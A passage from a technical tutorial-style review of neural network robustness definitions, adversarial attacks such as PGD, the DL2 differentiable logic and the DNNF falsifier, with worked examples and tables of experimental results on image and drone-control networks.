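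A large enough margin connects the two groups. If no score moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so a margin above 2δ at the original image guarantees that the class stays the same. The central theorem in Brau and colleagues' tutorial uses this to derive a safe distance, which equals the margin divided by 2L when distance is measured by the largest single change. For the two-input network, this gives 0.5 / (2 × 3), or about 0.083, half the true limit of 1/6. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that y_A falls as fast as y_B rises, but no change to the inputs makes both scores move that way at their maximum rates.

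A robust network is not necessarily useful. A network that returns the same ten scores for every image satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0, the best possible values, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. If c is the true label, the network fails classification robustness on the other 90% of images. If c is the class the network predicted for the original image, it satisfies the property on every image.

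Casadio and colleagues nevertheless prefer to compare with the network's own output where possible. A loss that compares with the label also penalises a network that is stable but wrong, so it mixes accuracy with robustness, and the engineer can no longer control the balance between them. This is a good reason to separate the two during training, but a robustness score then needs an accuracy score beside it. Brau and colleagues combine them in one measure, the share of inputs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. A third option is to compare the prediction at each nearby point with the true label of that point, which may differ from the label of the original image. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this "exact-in-the-ball" robustness and notes that researchers have studied it much less than the "constant-in-the-ball" kind. Exact-in-the-ball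 robustness requires a known true label for every possible input, which image datasets do not provide.

### How the derived attacks differ from ordinary PGD

Ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. The gradients of −log p and p have opposite signs in every input coordinate, so an attack that minimises p takes exactly the same steps. Ordinary PGD is therefore the attack derived from strong classification robustness, provided that the property refers to probabilities.

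Cross-entropy matches classification robustness exactly only with two classes, where p depends only on the margin. With ten classes, an input is still classified correctly if the true class has 30% and the other nine share the rest equally, but it is misclassified if the true class has 45% and one rival has 50%. Cross-entropy is higher in the first case, so an attack that maximizes it may select a harmless input over a counterexample, while an attack on the margin would select the counterexample.

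The difference from standard robustness is larger, because maximizing cross-entropy only lowers confidence in the true class. On the ambiguous seven, ordinary PGD would move toward the input with 49% confidence and away from the one with 91%. The attack derived from standard robustness allows the output to change in any direction.

In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, ordinary PGD starts at the centre and ends at (0.6, 0.4). This input happens to violate standard robustness with δ = 0.25 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 2.5. But y_A is still 1.0 there, so PGD misses the violation of strong classification robustness at (0.4, 0.4). A test using ordinary PGD would count the centre as secure for η = 0.9, even though a single step against the gradient of y_A reaches a counterexample.

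An attack on standard robustness has to start away from the original image, because the distance ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient gives no useful direction. At (0.52, 0.5), for instance, y_B has changed the most, and following its gradient leads to (0.6, 0.4). Moving the starting point does not help with every loss, however. The DL2 loss for standard robustness, which Flinkow and colleagues wrote out in 2025, is max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ). It is zero at (0.52, 0.5) and wherever else the property holds, so PGD has no gradient to follow until it has already found a violation. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that such vanishing gradients are one reason why networks trained with DL2 did worse than networks trained with losses that keep a nonzero gradient.

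*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives a construction that needs no special loss. It extends the network so that standard robustness of the old network becomes classification robustness of the new one. The new network outputs how much each score has risen and fallen from its value on the original image, plus a constant δ. Standard robustness holds exactly when the constant is the highest output for every allowed input. For the two-input network at (0.6, 0.4), the rises are 0 and 0.3, the falls are 0 and −0.3, and the constant is 0.25. The rise of 0.3 exceeds the constant, so the input is a counterexample. Wurm devised the construction to compare how hard the properties are to verify, but an attack on the margin could also use it.

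### Training for one definition and attacking under another

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The other was a reduced version of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with 12,660 training and 4,170 test images in ten classes, converted to greyscale at 48 by 48 pixels. The networks were small, with one layer of 100 ReLU units and ten outputs limited to the range from −100 to 100. They omitted softmax, the function that usually converts scores into probabilities, because the verifier, Marabou, could not handle it.

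The team compared several ways of training:

- **Baseline:** cross-entropy on the original images.
- **Data augmentation:** two extra copies of each image, altered by up to 0.1 either at random or with FGSM, under the original label. This corresponds to classification robustness.
- **Adversarial training:** cross-entropy on images that PGD had altered.
- **Logical constraints:** cross-entropy plus 0.2 times a DL2 loss for violating standard robustness (δ = 10), Lipschitz robustness (L = 10) or strong classification robustness (η = 0.52), at inputs found by PGD.

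The Lipschitz-trained network was thus penalized for violations, which encourages the property without enforcing it. Other Lipschitz training methods restrict the weights directly.

Most of these methods had little effect on accuracy. The baseline classified 88.2% of clothing images and 92.4% of traffic signs correctly. The three constraint losses stayed within 1.6 percentage points of those figures. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 85.1% on clothing and 83.5% on signs.

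The paper presents constraint security as curves over a range of ε values. Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by Lipschitz training, which outperformed training for standard robustness under both attacks. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness. Only the Lipschitz-trained clothing network offered some resistance to Lipschitz attacks.

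Data augmentation made the small networks less robust than the baseline. It improved an 18-layer convolutional network over the baseline, but by less than constraint training did. Random changes are poor training material because they rarely cause a violation. Under random sampling, standard robustness held 100% of the time and strong classification robustness held more than 98% of the time.

The attacks behind these curves may not have been fully derived from the properties. Casadio and colleagues refer to attacks on each definition, but they describe using PGD to choose inputs and the definition to test whether an input is a violation. Their formula for PGD follows the ordinary training loss. If the experiments did too, a search aimed at each property could have found more violations.

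For verification, the team shrank the hidden layer to 30 units and ran Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The table gives verified satisfaction in percent for each training method.

| Property checked | Baseline | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, clothing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Classification, signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard, clothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
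| Standard, signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. (The 65.8% is not a whole number of images out of 200, so that entry probably rests on a different count.)

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one. The Lipschitz column supports this, but the settings exaggerate the effect. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz property allows the scores to move by at most 1, while the standard property allows them to move by 10. Setting L = 100 would have made the two limits equal at the edge of the region, so part of the advantage may come from the stricter limit rather than from the Lipschitz form. The stricter limit also explains how a network can satisfy the standard property on every image and the Lipschitz property on none.

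This is also why the clothing network had 100% standard robustness but only 34% classification robustness. If each score can move by up to 10, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only when the top score originally leads the next highest by more than 20.

The evidence that strong classification training helps with classification robustness is very weak. On 200 images, the rises from 1.5% to 2.0% and from 0.5% to 1.0% each amount to one image. There was little theoretical reason to expect more, because a threshold of 0.52 is demanding for a probability but close to the middle of a scale from −100 to 100, where another class can easily score higher.

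Flinkow and colleagues, a team that included two of the original authors, returned to standard robustness in 2025. In their MNIST experiments, whose baseline the first section described, δ was 0.05 and the attack was a version of AutoPGD. Training with a differentiable logic changed the results as follows (all in percent):

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint security | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |
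| Constraint accuracy | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |

The experiment confirmed the main effect, that training for a property greatly improves resistance to attacks on that property. The DL2 and fuzzy-logic networks also show why the constant network matters in practice. Their constraint security is almost the same, but the fuzzy-logic network misclassifies more than four times as many ordinary images as the DL2 network. The experiment did not test networks against attacks on definitions other than the one they were trained for, so it neither supports nor weakens the 2022 comparison between definitions.

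### Choosing a definition

Casadio and colleagues compare the definitions by how easily people can interpret them, what they assume about the data and whether a verifier can check them. Classification robustness is the easiest to interpret, since its only parameter is ε. Standard and strong classification robustness each add a limit on the output. Lipschitz robustness is the hardest, because it is difficult to say what it means for the distance between two lists of probabilities to be at most L times the distance between two images.

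Standard and Lipschitz robustness assume less about the data than classification robustness, which makes sense only if no true class boundary passes within ε of an image. If a T-shirt and a shirt in the training set are less than 2ε apart, their regions overlap, and classification robustness requires the same picture to belong to both classes. Vehicle's tutorial shows that data augmentation has the same problem, because it can give the same region conflicting labels. Standard robustness allows the scores to change gradually from one class to the other. Casadio and colleagues accept that the condition on class boundaries usually holds for datasets with one label per image, so this objection matters most for ambiguous images.

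The choice of definition becomes decisive when the property has to hold for all inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that properties about small regions around known data guarantee nothing for inputs far from those regions. But classification robustness can't simply be extended to all inputs, because a network that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and two points just either side of it have different classes. Wurm shows that the only exceptions are very artificial functions in which two classes tie across a whole strip. Standard and Lipschitz robustness both have sensible global versions.

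In 2022, Casadio and colleagues judged that verifying Lipschitz robustness was not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, which was a drawback of that definition. Wurm showed that for ReLU networks, with the largest single change as the distance, checking classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness is co-NP-complete in each case, which suggests that the obstacle is not a difference in worst-case complexity. The practical difficulty remained in 2025, when *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* verified a weaker property that it describes as effectively equivalent to standard robustness.

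Designers can avoid the solver by building the Lipschitz bound into the network. Brau and colleagues explain that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so layers that never amplify a change produce a network with L = 1. The property then holds for every input, and a single run of the network gives the margin needed to calculate the safe distance around an image. Multiplying the layers' constants also gives a valid bound for an ordinary network, but the bound is usually so large that the safe distance is too small to be useful. Even a network with a built-in bound needs training that produces large margins.

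Casadio and colleagues recommend training for Lipschitz robustness and verifying standard robustness, and using neither of the classification properties. Part of their argument was that classification robustness could not serve as a training loss, because picking the class with the highest score is not differentiable. Flinkow and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by writing the property as a set of comparisons, in which the true class must score at least as high as each of the others. Every differentiable logic they tested, including DL2, could turn these comparisons into a loss, although the share of images that a verifier could then prove robust ranged from none to about half.

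The recommendation has had a mixed reception. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses standard robustness as its worked example, but Flinkow and colleagues observed in 2025 that most verification research still focuses on classification robustness.

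## DL2: turning a logical formula into an attack and a training loss

Each definition of robustness in the previous section came with its own attack objective, which someone had to work out by hand. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), a system from ETH Zurich, computes the objective from the logical formula, using a short list of rules that turn any combination of comparisons into a loss (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019). A program can use this loss to search for inputs that satisfy a formula while the network is fixed, or to change the weights during training so that the network satisfies one.

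### The translation rules

A DL2 formula compares numerical expressions, such as two scores, or a distance and a limit. It joins the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The loss L is never negative, and the rules are:

- L(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0), the amount by which s exceeds t;
- L(s ≠ t) = ξ if s and t are equal, and 0 otherwise, where ξ is a positive constant;
- L(F and G) = L(F) + L(G);
- L(F or G) = L(F) · L(G).

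DL2 defines the other comparisons using ≤ and ≠. "s = t" means "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", which gives a loss of |s − t|, and "s < t" means "s ≤ t and s ≠ t". Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that its value hardly mattered.

DL2 removes "not" from a formula by moving it inward until it reaches a comparison, then replacing the comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (F and G)" becomes "not F or not G", and "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s". A separate rule for "not" that used only the loss would have to turn every positive loss into 0 and a loss of 0 into something positive, so it would have no useful gradient.

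The central theorem is that L(F) is zero exactly when F holds. The reason is simple: two non-negative numbers have a sum of zero only if both are zero, and a product of zero if at least one is. (A table of logics in Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 paper lists the product under "and" and the sum under "or". With the rules that way round, "F and G" would count as true whenever F alone was true. The table in their 2026 paper has the original order.)

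Property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark fails when the COC score is at least as high as each of the other four scores, which is four comparisons joined by "and". Under these rules, the loss for the violation is the sum of the amounts by which other scores exceed COC. If COC scores 1 and the others score 3, 2, 0 and 0, the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. The objective described earlier for this property used only the highest of the other scores and would give 2. Both reach zero at the same inputs, but the sum also falls when COC gets closer to the second-highest of the other scores.

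DL2 translates "or" by multiplying the losses of the two conditions. For "x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1", the loss between the two thresholds is (x + 1)(1 − x), or 1 − x². At x = 0.5 the loss is 0.75, and a search that lowers the loss moves x up towards 1, the nearer solution. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the search has no direction to follow. This is rarely a problem in practice. Fischer and colleagues tried the same kind of formula with thresholds into the millions, and every run found a solution.

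### Fuzzy logic as an alternative

Fuzzy logics, which are older than DL2, allow a statement to be partly true, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) puts several of them in a common framework with DL2. In the table, a and b are the values of the statements A and B.

| Logic | Value of "true" | A and B | A or B | Not A |
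|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | a + b | a · b | moved inward |
| Gödel | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Product | 1 | a · b | a + b − a·b | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |

To use a fuzzy logic in training, one subtracts the truth value from 1 and treats the result as a loss.

The choice of connective affects the gradient. Suppose A and B both have a truth value of 0.2. Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0 and stays at 0 after any small change, so gradient descent cannot start. Fischer and colleagues raised this objection to Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system with the same connective. Gödel "and" changes only with the smaller of the two values. The product changes with both, but weakly when both are small. The gradient of DL2's sum always includes both terms at full weight.

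Fuzzy logics also lack a way to compare two numbers, so researchers have to add one. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, gave "s ≤ t" the truth value 1 − max(s − t, 0)/(|s| + |t|). This makes "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" equally false, whereas their DL2 losses are 1 and 1,000. But a relative scale works badly with fuzzy negation. As Ślusarz and colleagues point out, "5 ≤ 3" then has a truth value of 0.75, so "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true, gets 0.25. DL2 rewrites the negation as "3 < 5" and gives it a loss of 0.

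Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that no logic was clearly best for training. One of their rules required the total probability of each group of similar traffic signs to be either very high or very low. DL2 raised the share of images that met this rule from 50.0% to 77.3%, and four fuzzy versions of "and" reached 74.2% to 78.4%. On a CIFAR-10 rule built from implications, DL2 reached 52.2%, while the fuzzy logics reached 72.9% to 90.7%. The researchers suspected that they had chosen a bad weight for DL2's loss, because the results depended heavily on that weight. Neither test involved an attack, since both rules concerned only the images in the dataset.

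### Which loss an attack should follow

Under DL2's rules, an attacker can search for counterexamples by maximising the loss of the postcondition or by minimising the loss of its negation. In the two-input network from the first section, the postcondition is that y_A is at least y_B. Its loss, max(y_B − y_A, 0), is positive only at counterexamples. The negation, y_A < y_B, has the loss max(y_A − y_B, 0), plus ξ if the scores tie, which is zero only at counterexamples. The two searches are logically equivalent, but they give PGD very different gradients.

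| Input | Margin | Loss of the postcondition | Loss of its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the centre | 0.5 | 0, no gradient | 0.5 |
| (0.65, 0.35) | 0.05 | 0, no gradient | 0.05 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0, no gradient |

An attack that maximises the first loss has no gradient to follow from the centre, just like the DL2 loss for standard robustness in the previous section. Random restarts help only if one lands on a counterexample. An attack that minimises the second loss takes the same two steps to (0.7, 0.3) as ordinary PGD in the first section.

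DL2's training procedure minimises the loss of the negation. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, use PGD to look for an allowed input that minimises the loss of the negated property.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss of the property itself at the inputs found in part 2.

The search uses one loss and the weight update uses the other. If the search ends at an input where the property holds, the loss in part 3 is zero and the logical term does not change the weights. Fischer and colleagues also added cross-entropy loss in all their experiments to keep predictions accurate.

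Minimising the negation also has a weakness, because its loss reaches zero as soon as the search enters the violating region, so the search can stop before it reaches the worst violation. In the example, it could stop at (0.68, 0.32), where y_B leads by only 0.04, rather than at the corner, where y_B leads by 0.1. The weight update would then start from a loss less than half as large as at the corner.

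Subtracting the second loss from the first gives y_B − y_A (apart from ties), the negative of the margin, which has a gradient on both sides of the boundary. Some later logics, including Quantitative Linear Logic, define such signed losses for whole formulas.

Several later papers reverse the direction of DL2's search. In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Flinkow and colleagues define the inner step as maximising the property's own loss, whichever logic produced it. Their 2026 results show that a DL2 loss can miss many counterexamples when used this way. They trained MNIST networks with DL2 to keep the true class's score above 0.7 whenever each pixel changed by up to 0.1. An attack using the DL2 loss found no counterexample on any test image, giving a constraint security of 100%. An attack on the same networks using a signed loss lowered the average to 62.7%. The two losses differ here because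 DL2's is cut off at zero. Their treatment of "and" and "or" has no effect, since the rule is a single comparison. The result is evidence against maximising a DL2 loss, but it does not test the search that Fischer and colleagues proposed.

With more than two classes, the negated property usually contains "or". Classification robustness fails if at least one other class scores higher than the true class, so the loss of the negation is the product of the true class's leads over the other classes. If the leads are 1 and 4, the product is 4. Reducing the smaller lead by 0.1 lowers the product by 0.4, while reducing the larger by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.1. The gradient therefore puts the most weight on the smallest lead.

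### Keeping the search inside the allowed region

An attack must also respect the precondition. Applied to the whole negated property, "P and not Q", DL2's rules would add a penalty for leaving the allowed region to the loss of the negated postcondition. For the two-input network, the sum is

max(‖x − x̂‖ − ε, 0) + max(y_A − y_B, 0),

where x̂ is the centre and the distance is the largest single change.

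The theorem still applies to this sum, but the two terms may differ greatly in size. If both scores are multiplied by 1,000, the second term starts at 500, while one step outside the square adds less than 1 to the first. The scores then dominate the gradient, and the search can easily leave the square. Fischer and colleagues note that ordinary gradient methods tend to optimise one term greedily in such cases.

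DL2 solves this problem by removing the precondition from the loss. It identifies conditions in the formula that confine the input to a convex set with a fast projection, such as an L1, L2 or L∞ ball or a line segment. PGD then enforces these conditions by projecting after every step, and only the negated postcondition remains in the loss. For images, the region is the ε-cube clipped to pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a hyper-rectangle.

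### Querying a trained network

DL2 has a query language, modelled on the database language SQL, for searches on a trained network. The counterexample search for the two-input network could read:

```
find x[2]
where x in [0.3, 0.7],
      class(N(x)) = 1
init  x = [0.5, 0.5]
```

`find` declares the unknown input and its size, `where` lists the conditions, and `init` sets the starting point. Here, class 1 is B. As in a VNN-LIB file, the user describes the input they want to find. The user can also search for an image that two classifiers label differently, or one that switches off a particular unit in a network.

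For queries, DL2 replaces PGD with L-BFGS-B, a slower but more sophisticated optimiser that accepts a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Passing simple bounds directly to the optimiser removes many terms from the loss. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, requiring every value to lie between 0 and 255 would otherwise add 6,144 comparisons. If the loss stays above zero for a certain time, DL2 restarts from new values.

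Fischer and colleagues wrote 18 query templates and filled in each ten times per dataset, with different networks, classes and images. They used 21 networks, 11 of them classifiers, and allowed two minutes per query. The table leaves out the first template, which only runs a network on a given image. ImageNet has fewer queries because two templates needed image generators or related networks that the team did not have for it.

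| Dataset | Queries solved | Solved when the image had to stay close to a given one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 168 of 170 | 29 of 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 168 of 170 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 170 of 170 | 30 of 30 |
| GTSRB | 158 of 170 | 26 of 30 |
| ImageNet | 121 of 150 | 2 of 30 |

Overall, DL2 solved about 95% of the queries. The last column covers three templates that limit the distance from an existing image. These are the closest to a standard adversarial attack, and almost all of their ImageNet queries failed. DL2 solved 119 of the 120 other ImageNet queries.

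Fischer and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the unsolved queries have a solution. But the ImageNet classifiers were ordinary pretrained networks, so exceptional robustness is unlikely to explain the failures. A more plausible explanation is how DL2 handles distance in queries. It splits the distance limit into one condition per pixel value, because the largest change alone gives a gradient for only one pixel value. These conditions stay in the loss as penalties, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 of them. The limit describes a box, so DL2 could have passed it to the optimiser as bounds, much as it does in training.

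Another experiment suggests that long formulas are hard to optimise. The team looked for changes to a handwritten 9 that would make a network classify it as another digit, and required the changes to increase from left to right along each row. With all 756 row conditions, DL2 found a solution for each of the nine target digits, in 101 seconds on average. When the changes also had to increase down every column, for a total of 1,512 conditions, it found a solution for one of the nine within five minutes.

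### Training with constraints

The training experiments covered rules about existing images and rules about every image in a region. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the region rules. Each entry gives the result of training on cross-entropy alone, then the result with DL2's loss added.

| Rule | Dataset | Constraint accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 99.95 | 92.18 → 92.18 |
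| Lipschitz robustness | MNIST | 0.00 → 100.00 | 99.62 → 99.56 |
| Lipschitz robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 |
| Class similarity | CIFAR-10 | 50.47 → 99.42 | 91.89 → 88.99 |
| Line segment | MNIST | 17.58 → 42.19 | 98.27 → 97.60 |
| Line segment | Fashion-MNIST | 21.24 → 53.16 | 88.58 → 87.77 |

For the first four rows, each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The Lipschitz rule compares the network's outputs on two images, so the attack searched for both at once. Class similarity encodes background knowledge, for example that a picture of a car should score higher as a truck than as a dog. The line-segment rule requires the network's output on a blend of two images to be close to the same blend of its outputs on those images. For this rule, the attack could move only along the line between the two images.

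Fischer and colleagues call their main measure constraint accuracy, but for these rules it must be what Casadio and colleagues later named constraint security. Random changes seldom break strong classification robustness, so a baseline score of 0% makes sense only if the inputs came from an attack.

The 99.95% in the first row looks too high. The rule, as printed, requires the true class to keep a probability above 0.52. (The formula compares 0.52 with the logarithm of the probability, which can never exceed 0, so this is presumably a slip.) On a misclassified image, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the unaltered image already violates the rule. A network with 92.18% prediction accuracy therefore cannot satisfy the rule on 99.95% of images. The results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain the same contradiction. Perhaps the experiment used raw scores instead of probabilities,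 as a worked example in the paper does. If so, the 99.95% is weak evidence about whether attacks change the prediction, because the true class can have a raw score above 0.52 and still score lower than another class.

The other rows are more informative because they show drawbacks as well as gains. Lipschitz training on Fashion-MNIST lowered prediction accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Training with the line-segment rule more than doubled constraint accuracy, but the attack still found violations on about half of the images.

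Training also became much slower. The paper reports an overhead of roughly ten times for rules about whole regions, but its detailed timings vary widely. For strong classification robustness on MNIST, with 50 PGD steps per image, one pass through the training data went from 14 to 866 seconds. At that rate, the full 200 passes take about two days instead of 47 minutes.

Rules about existing images need no search, and using them roughly doubled the training time. Flinkow and colleagues observed in 2023 that ordinary networks already satisfied some of these rules. One robustness rule for pairs of similar Fashion-MNIST images held 94.5% of the time without DL2 and 98.4% with it.

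Such rules are most useful where labels are scarce. CIFAR-100 sorts images into 100 classes in 20 groups, such as people or trees. Fischer and colleagues gave a network labels for a fifth of the training images. They used another three fifths without labels, requiring each group's total probability to be close to 0 or 1. This raised prediction accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and constraint accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%.

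In another experiment, a network learned to compute shortest distances in graphs of 15 points without seeing a correct answer. Its loss came entirely from a formula requiring, among other things, that the distances of neighbouring points differ by at most one. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the answers and 0.668 for always guessing a distance of 1.

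### What a loss close to zero means

DL2's theorem gives a logical meaning to only one value of the loss, zero. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) that this is of little use, because in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero. Experiments show that lowering the loss makes networks satisfy the formula more often, but the theorem does not explain why.

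The size of a positive loss depends on how the user writes the formula. At the counterexample (0.7, 0.3), the loss of "y_A is at least y_B" is 0.1. Writing the same condition twice, joined by "and", doubles the loss to 0.2. Joining the two copies with "or" instead squares it to 0.01, even though all three formulas are logically equivalent. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 raises the first loss to 100 without changing any prediction. So no fixed threshold can separate serious violations from slight ones.

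A product can give even an extreme violation a small loss. In the CIFAR-100 rule, a group with a total probability of 0.5 is as far as possible from both permitted ends of the scale, but its loss is below 0.25.

Training complicates this further by averaging the loss over many images. An average loss of 0.001 could mean that one image in a thousand breaks the rule by 1, or that every image breaks it by 0.001, which is a thousand times as many violations.

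Even a loss of exactly zero does not prove that the property holds for every input. Ślusarz and colleagues point out that DL2's language has no "for every" and that DL2 instead relies on PGD to search for counterexamples, which it can miss. Capucci and colleagues have since constructed a logic in which every value of the loss has a logical meaning, but their result so far covers only formulas without "for every".

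## DNNF: rewriting a property so that standard attacks can search for violations

DNNF (Deep Neural Network Falsifier) adds layers to the network so that every violation of the property becomes a misclassification, and then runs existing attacks on the extended network. DL2 instead leaves the network unchanged and builds a new loss for every formula.

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), use DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, to show why properties need rewriting. DroNet takes a greyscale camera image of 200 by 200 pixels and predicts a steering angle and the probability of an imminent collision. One sensible rule is that if this probability is at most 0.1, the angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Standard attacks try to change a predicted class, but this rule concerns two numbers instead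 of classes.

### Rewriting a small property

The two-input network from the first section can have a rule of the same shape, if y_A and y_B stand for two measurements instead of class scores:

for all x1 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.7, if y_A ≥ 1.1, then 0 ≤ y_B ≤ 0.8.

DNNF rewrites it in five steps:

1. Negate the property. A counterexample is an input in the square with y_A ≥ 1.1 and either y_B < 0 or y_B > 0.8.
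2. Put the negation into disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives (disjuncts) joined by "or", each consisting of comparisons joined by "and". Here the disjuncts are "y_A ≥ 1.1 and y_B < 0" and "y_A ≥ 1.1 and y_B > 0.8", both with x in the square. Each disjunct becomes a separate problem.
3. Write every comparison as a weighted sum that is at most a constant. For example, y_A ≥ 1.1 becomes −y_A ≤ −1.1.
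4. Add a layer before the network that maps a unit box, in which every input runs from 0 to 1, onto the allowed inputs. Here x1 = 0.3 + 0.4·z1 and x2 = 0.3 + 0.4·z2.
5. Add two layers after the network. The first has one ReLU unit for each remaining comparison, which outputs the amount by which the comparison fails, or zero if it holds. The second has two outputs. Output 0 is the sum of these units, and output 1 is always zero.

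For the second disjunct, output 0 is ReLU(1.1 − y_A) + ReLU(0.8 − y_B). The result is a two-class classifier. Whatever the original rule was, the new property is that output 0 is greater than output 1 for every z in the unit box. A counterexample is an input for which both outputs are zero.

At the centre of the square, y_A is 1.0 and y_B is 0.5, so output 0 is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Raising x1 helps with both comparisons, while changing x2 helps with one exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the gradient with respect to x2 is zero. An FGSM step of 0.5 in the unit box therefore raises z1 from 0.5 to 1 and leaves z2 unchanged, which gives x = (0.7, 0.5). At that point y_A is 1.2 and y_B is 0.9, which breaks the rule. The first disjunct has no counterexample for an attack to find, because a ReLU output is never negative.

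Output 0 is the same as DL2's loss for the disjunct, apart from the treatment of strict inequalities. The two methods handle "or" differently. DL2 multiplies the losses of the alternatives, so the impossible condition y_B < 0 also affects the gradient. At the centre, a sign step on DL2's loss raises both inputs and reaches (0.7, 0.7), where y_B is 0.7 and the rule holds. PGD would recover with further steps, but DNNF avoids the interference by attacking each disjunct separately.

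### Why the rewritten problems are equivalent to the original

The original property holds exactly when all the rewritten properties hold. An input that violates the original property satisfies at least one disjunct of its negation. The first added layer can produce that input from some point in the unit box, and all the ReLU units for that disjunct are then zero, so the outputs tie. Conversely, output 0 is a sum of non-negative numbers, so the outputs tie only if every comparison in the disjunct holds. The first added layer then maps the point the attack finds to a counterexample to the original property.

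This argument also covers input conditions that do not form a box. DNNF passes a copy of the input around the network to the final layers, where a condition such as x1 ≥ x2 can have its own ReLU unit. Properties that compare several networks work too, because DNNF can join the networks into one.

Shriver and colleagues checked 17 verification benchmarks and concluded that the algorithm could express every property in 16 of them. The exception included a cruise-control property about behaviour over time. Their software fully supported only 13 of the benchmarks, because it accepted only boxes as input regions. The count of 16 is generous, because it includes properties that limit the L1 distance from an image. An L1 ball in n dimensions has 2ⁿ flat faces, and each face needs its own inequality. The network for these properties has 30,000 inputs, so the ball would need 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ inequalities.

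DNNV, the translation tool described earlier, uses the same rewriting to adapt properties to verifiers. In an example from Shriver and colleagues' DNNV paper, the property requires that if a network classifies an image as a coat, it must score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". The verifier MIPVerify cannot handle this property directly, but it can handle the robustness problem that DNNV produces from it. For verifiers that expect a limit on an output value, DNNV's *Property Reduction* describes a variant whose postcondition is that output 0 is greater than zero.

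DNNV also simplifies the network, for instance by merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it. With these changes, the verifier Planet could run on 16 instead of 5 of the 19 benchmarks in the DNNV study. *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022) extended the approach to models of a network's environment.

### Violations found and time taken

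Shriver and colleagues ran five standard attacks through DNNF: L-BFGS, FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and BIM, which resembles PGD but has no random start. They also ran TensorFuzz, which generates random inputs. For comparison, they ran four verifiers (Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify). Each run had up to an hour and eight processor cores. The table shows the combined results on three groups of problems.

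| Problems | Number | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found through DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle of a self-driving car (DAVE) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Relations between MNIST scores | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Steering limits for DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The DAVE problems apply 50 rules to each of two networks, so they show the effect of network size. On the smaller network, with 10,277 neurons, Neurify found 33 violations and ran out of time on the other 17 rules. Four of the falsifiers found more violations and were almost ten times as fast. On the larger network, with 82,669 neurons, no verifier found a violation, and Neurify ran out of memory. The falsifiers' median time to find a violation rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

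Verifiers did much better on the small ACAS Xu networks, where Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers. DNNF still found three violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz was the best falsifier on these networks, which fits the finding in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* that a few random points often include a violation. On DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs rather than five, TensorFuzz found no violations, while BIM found 74, PGD 73 and FGSM 69.

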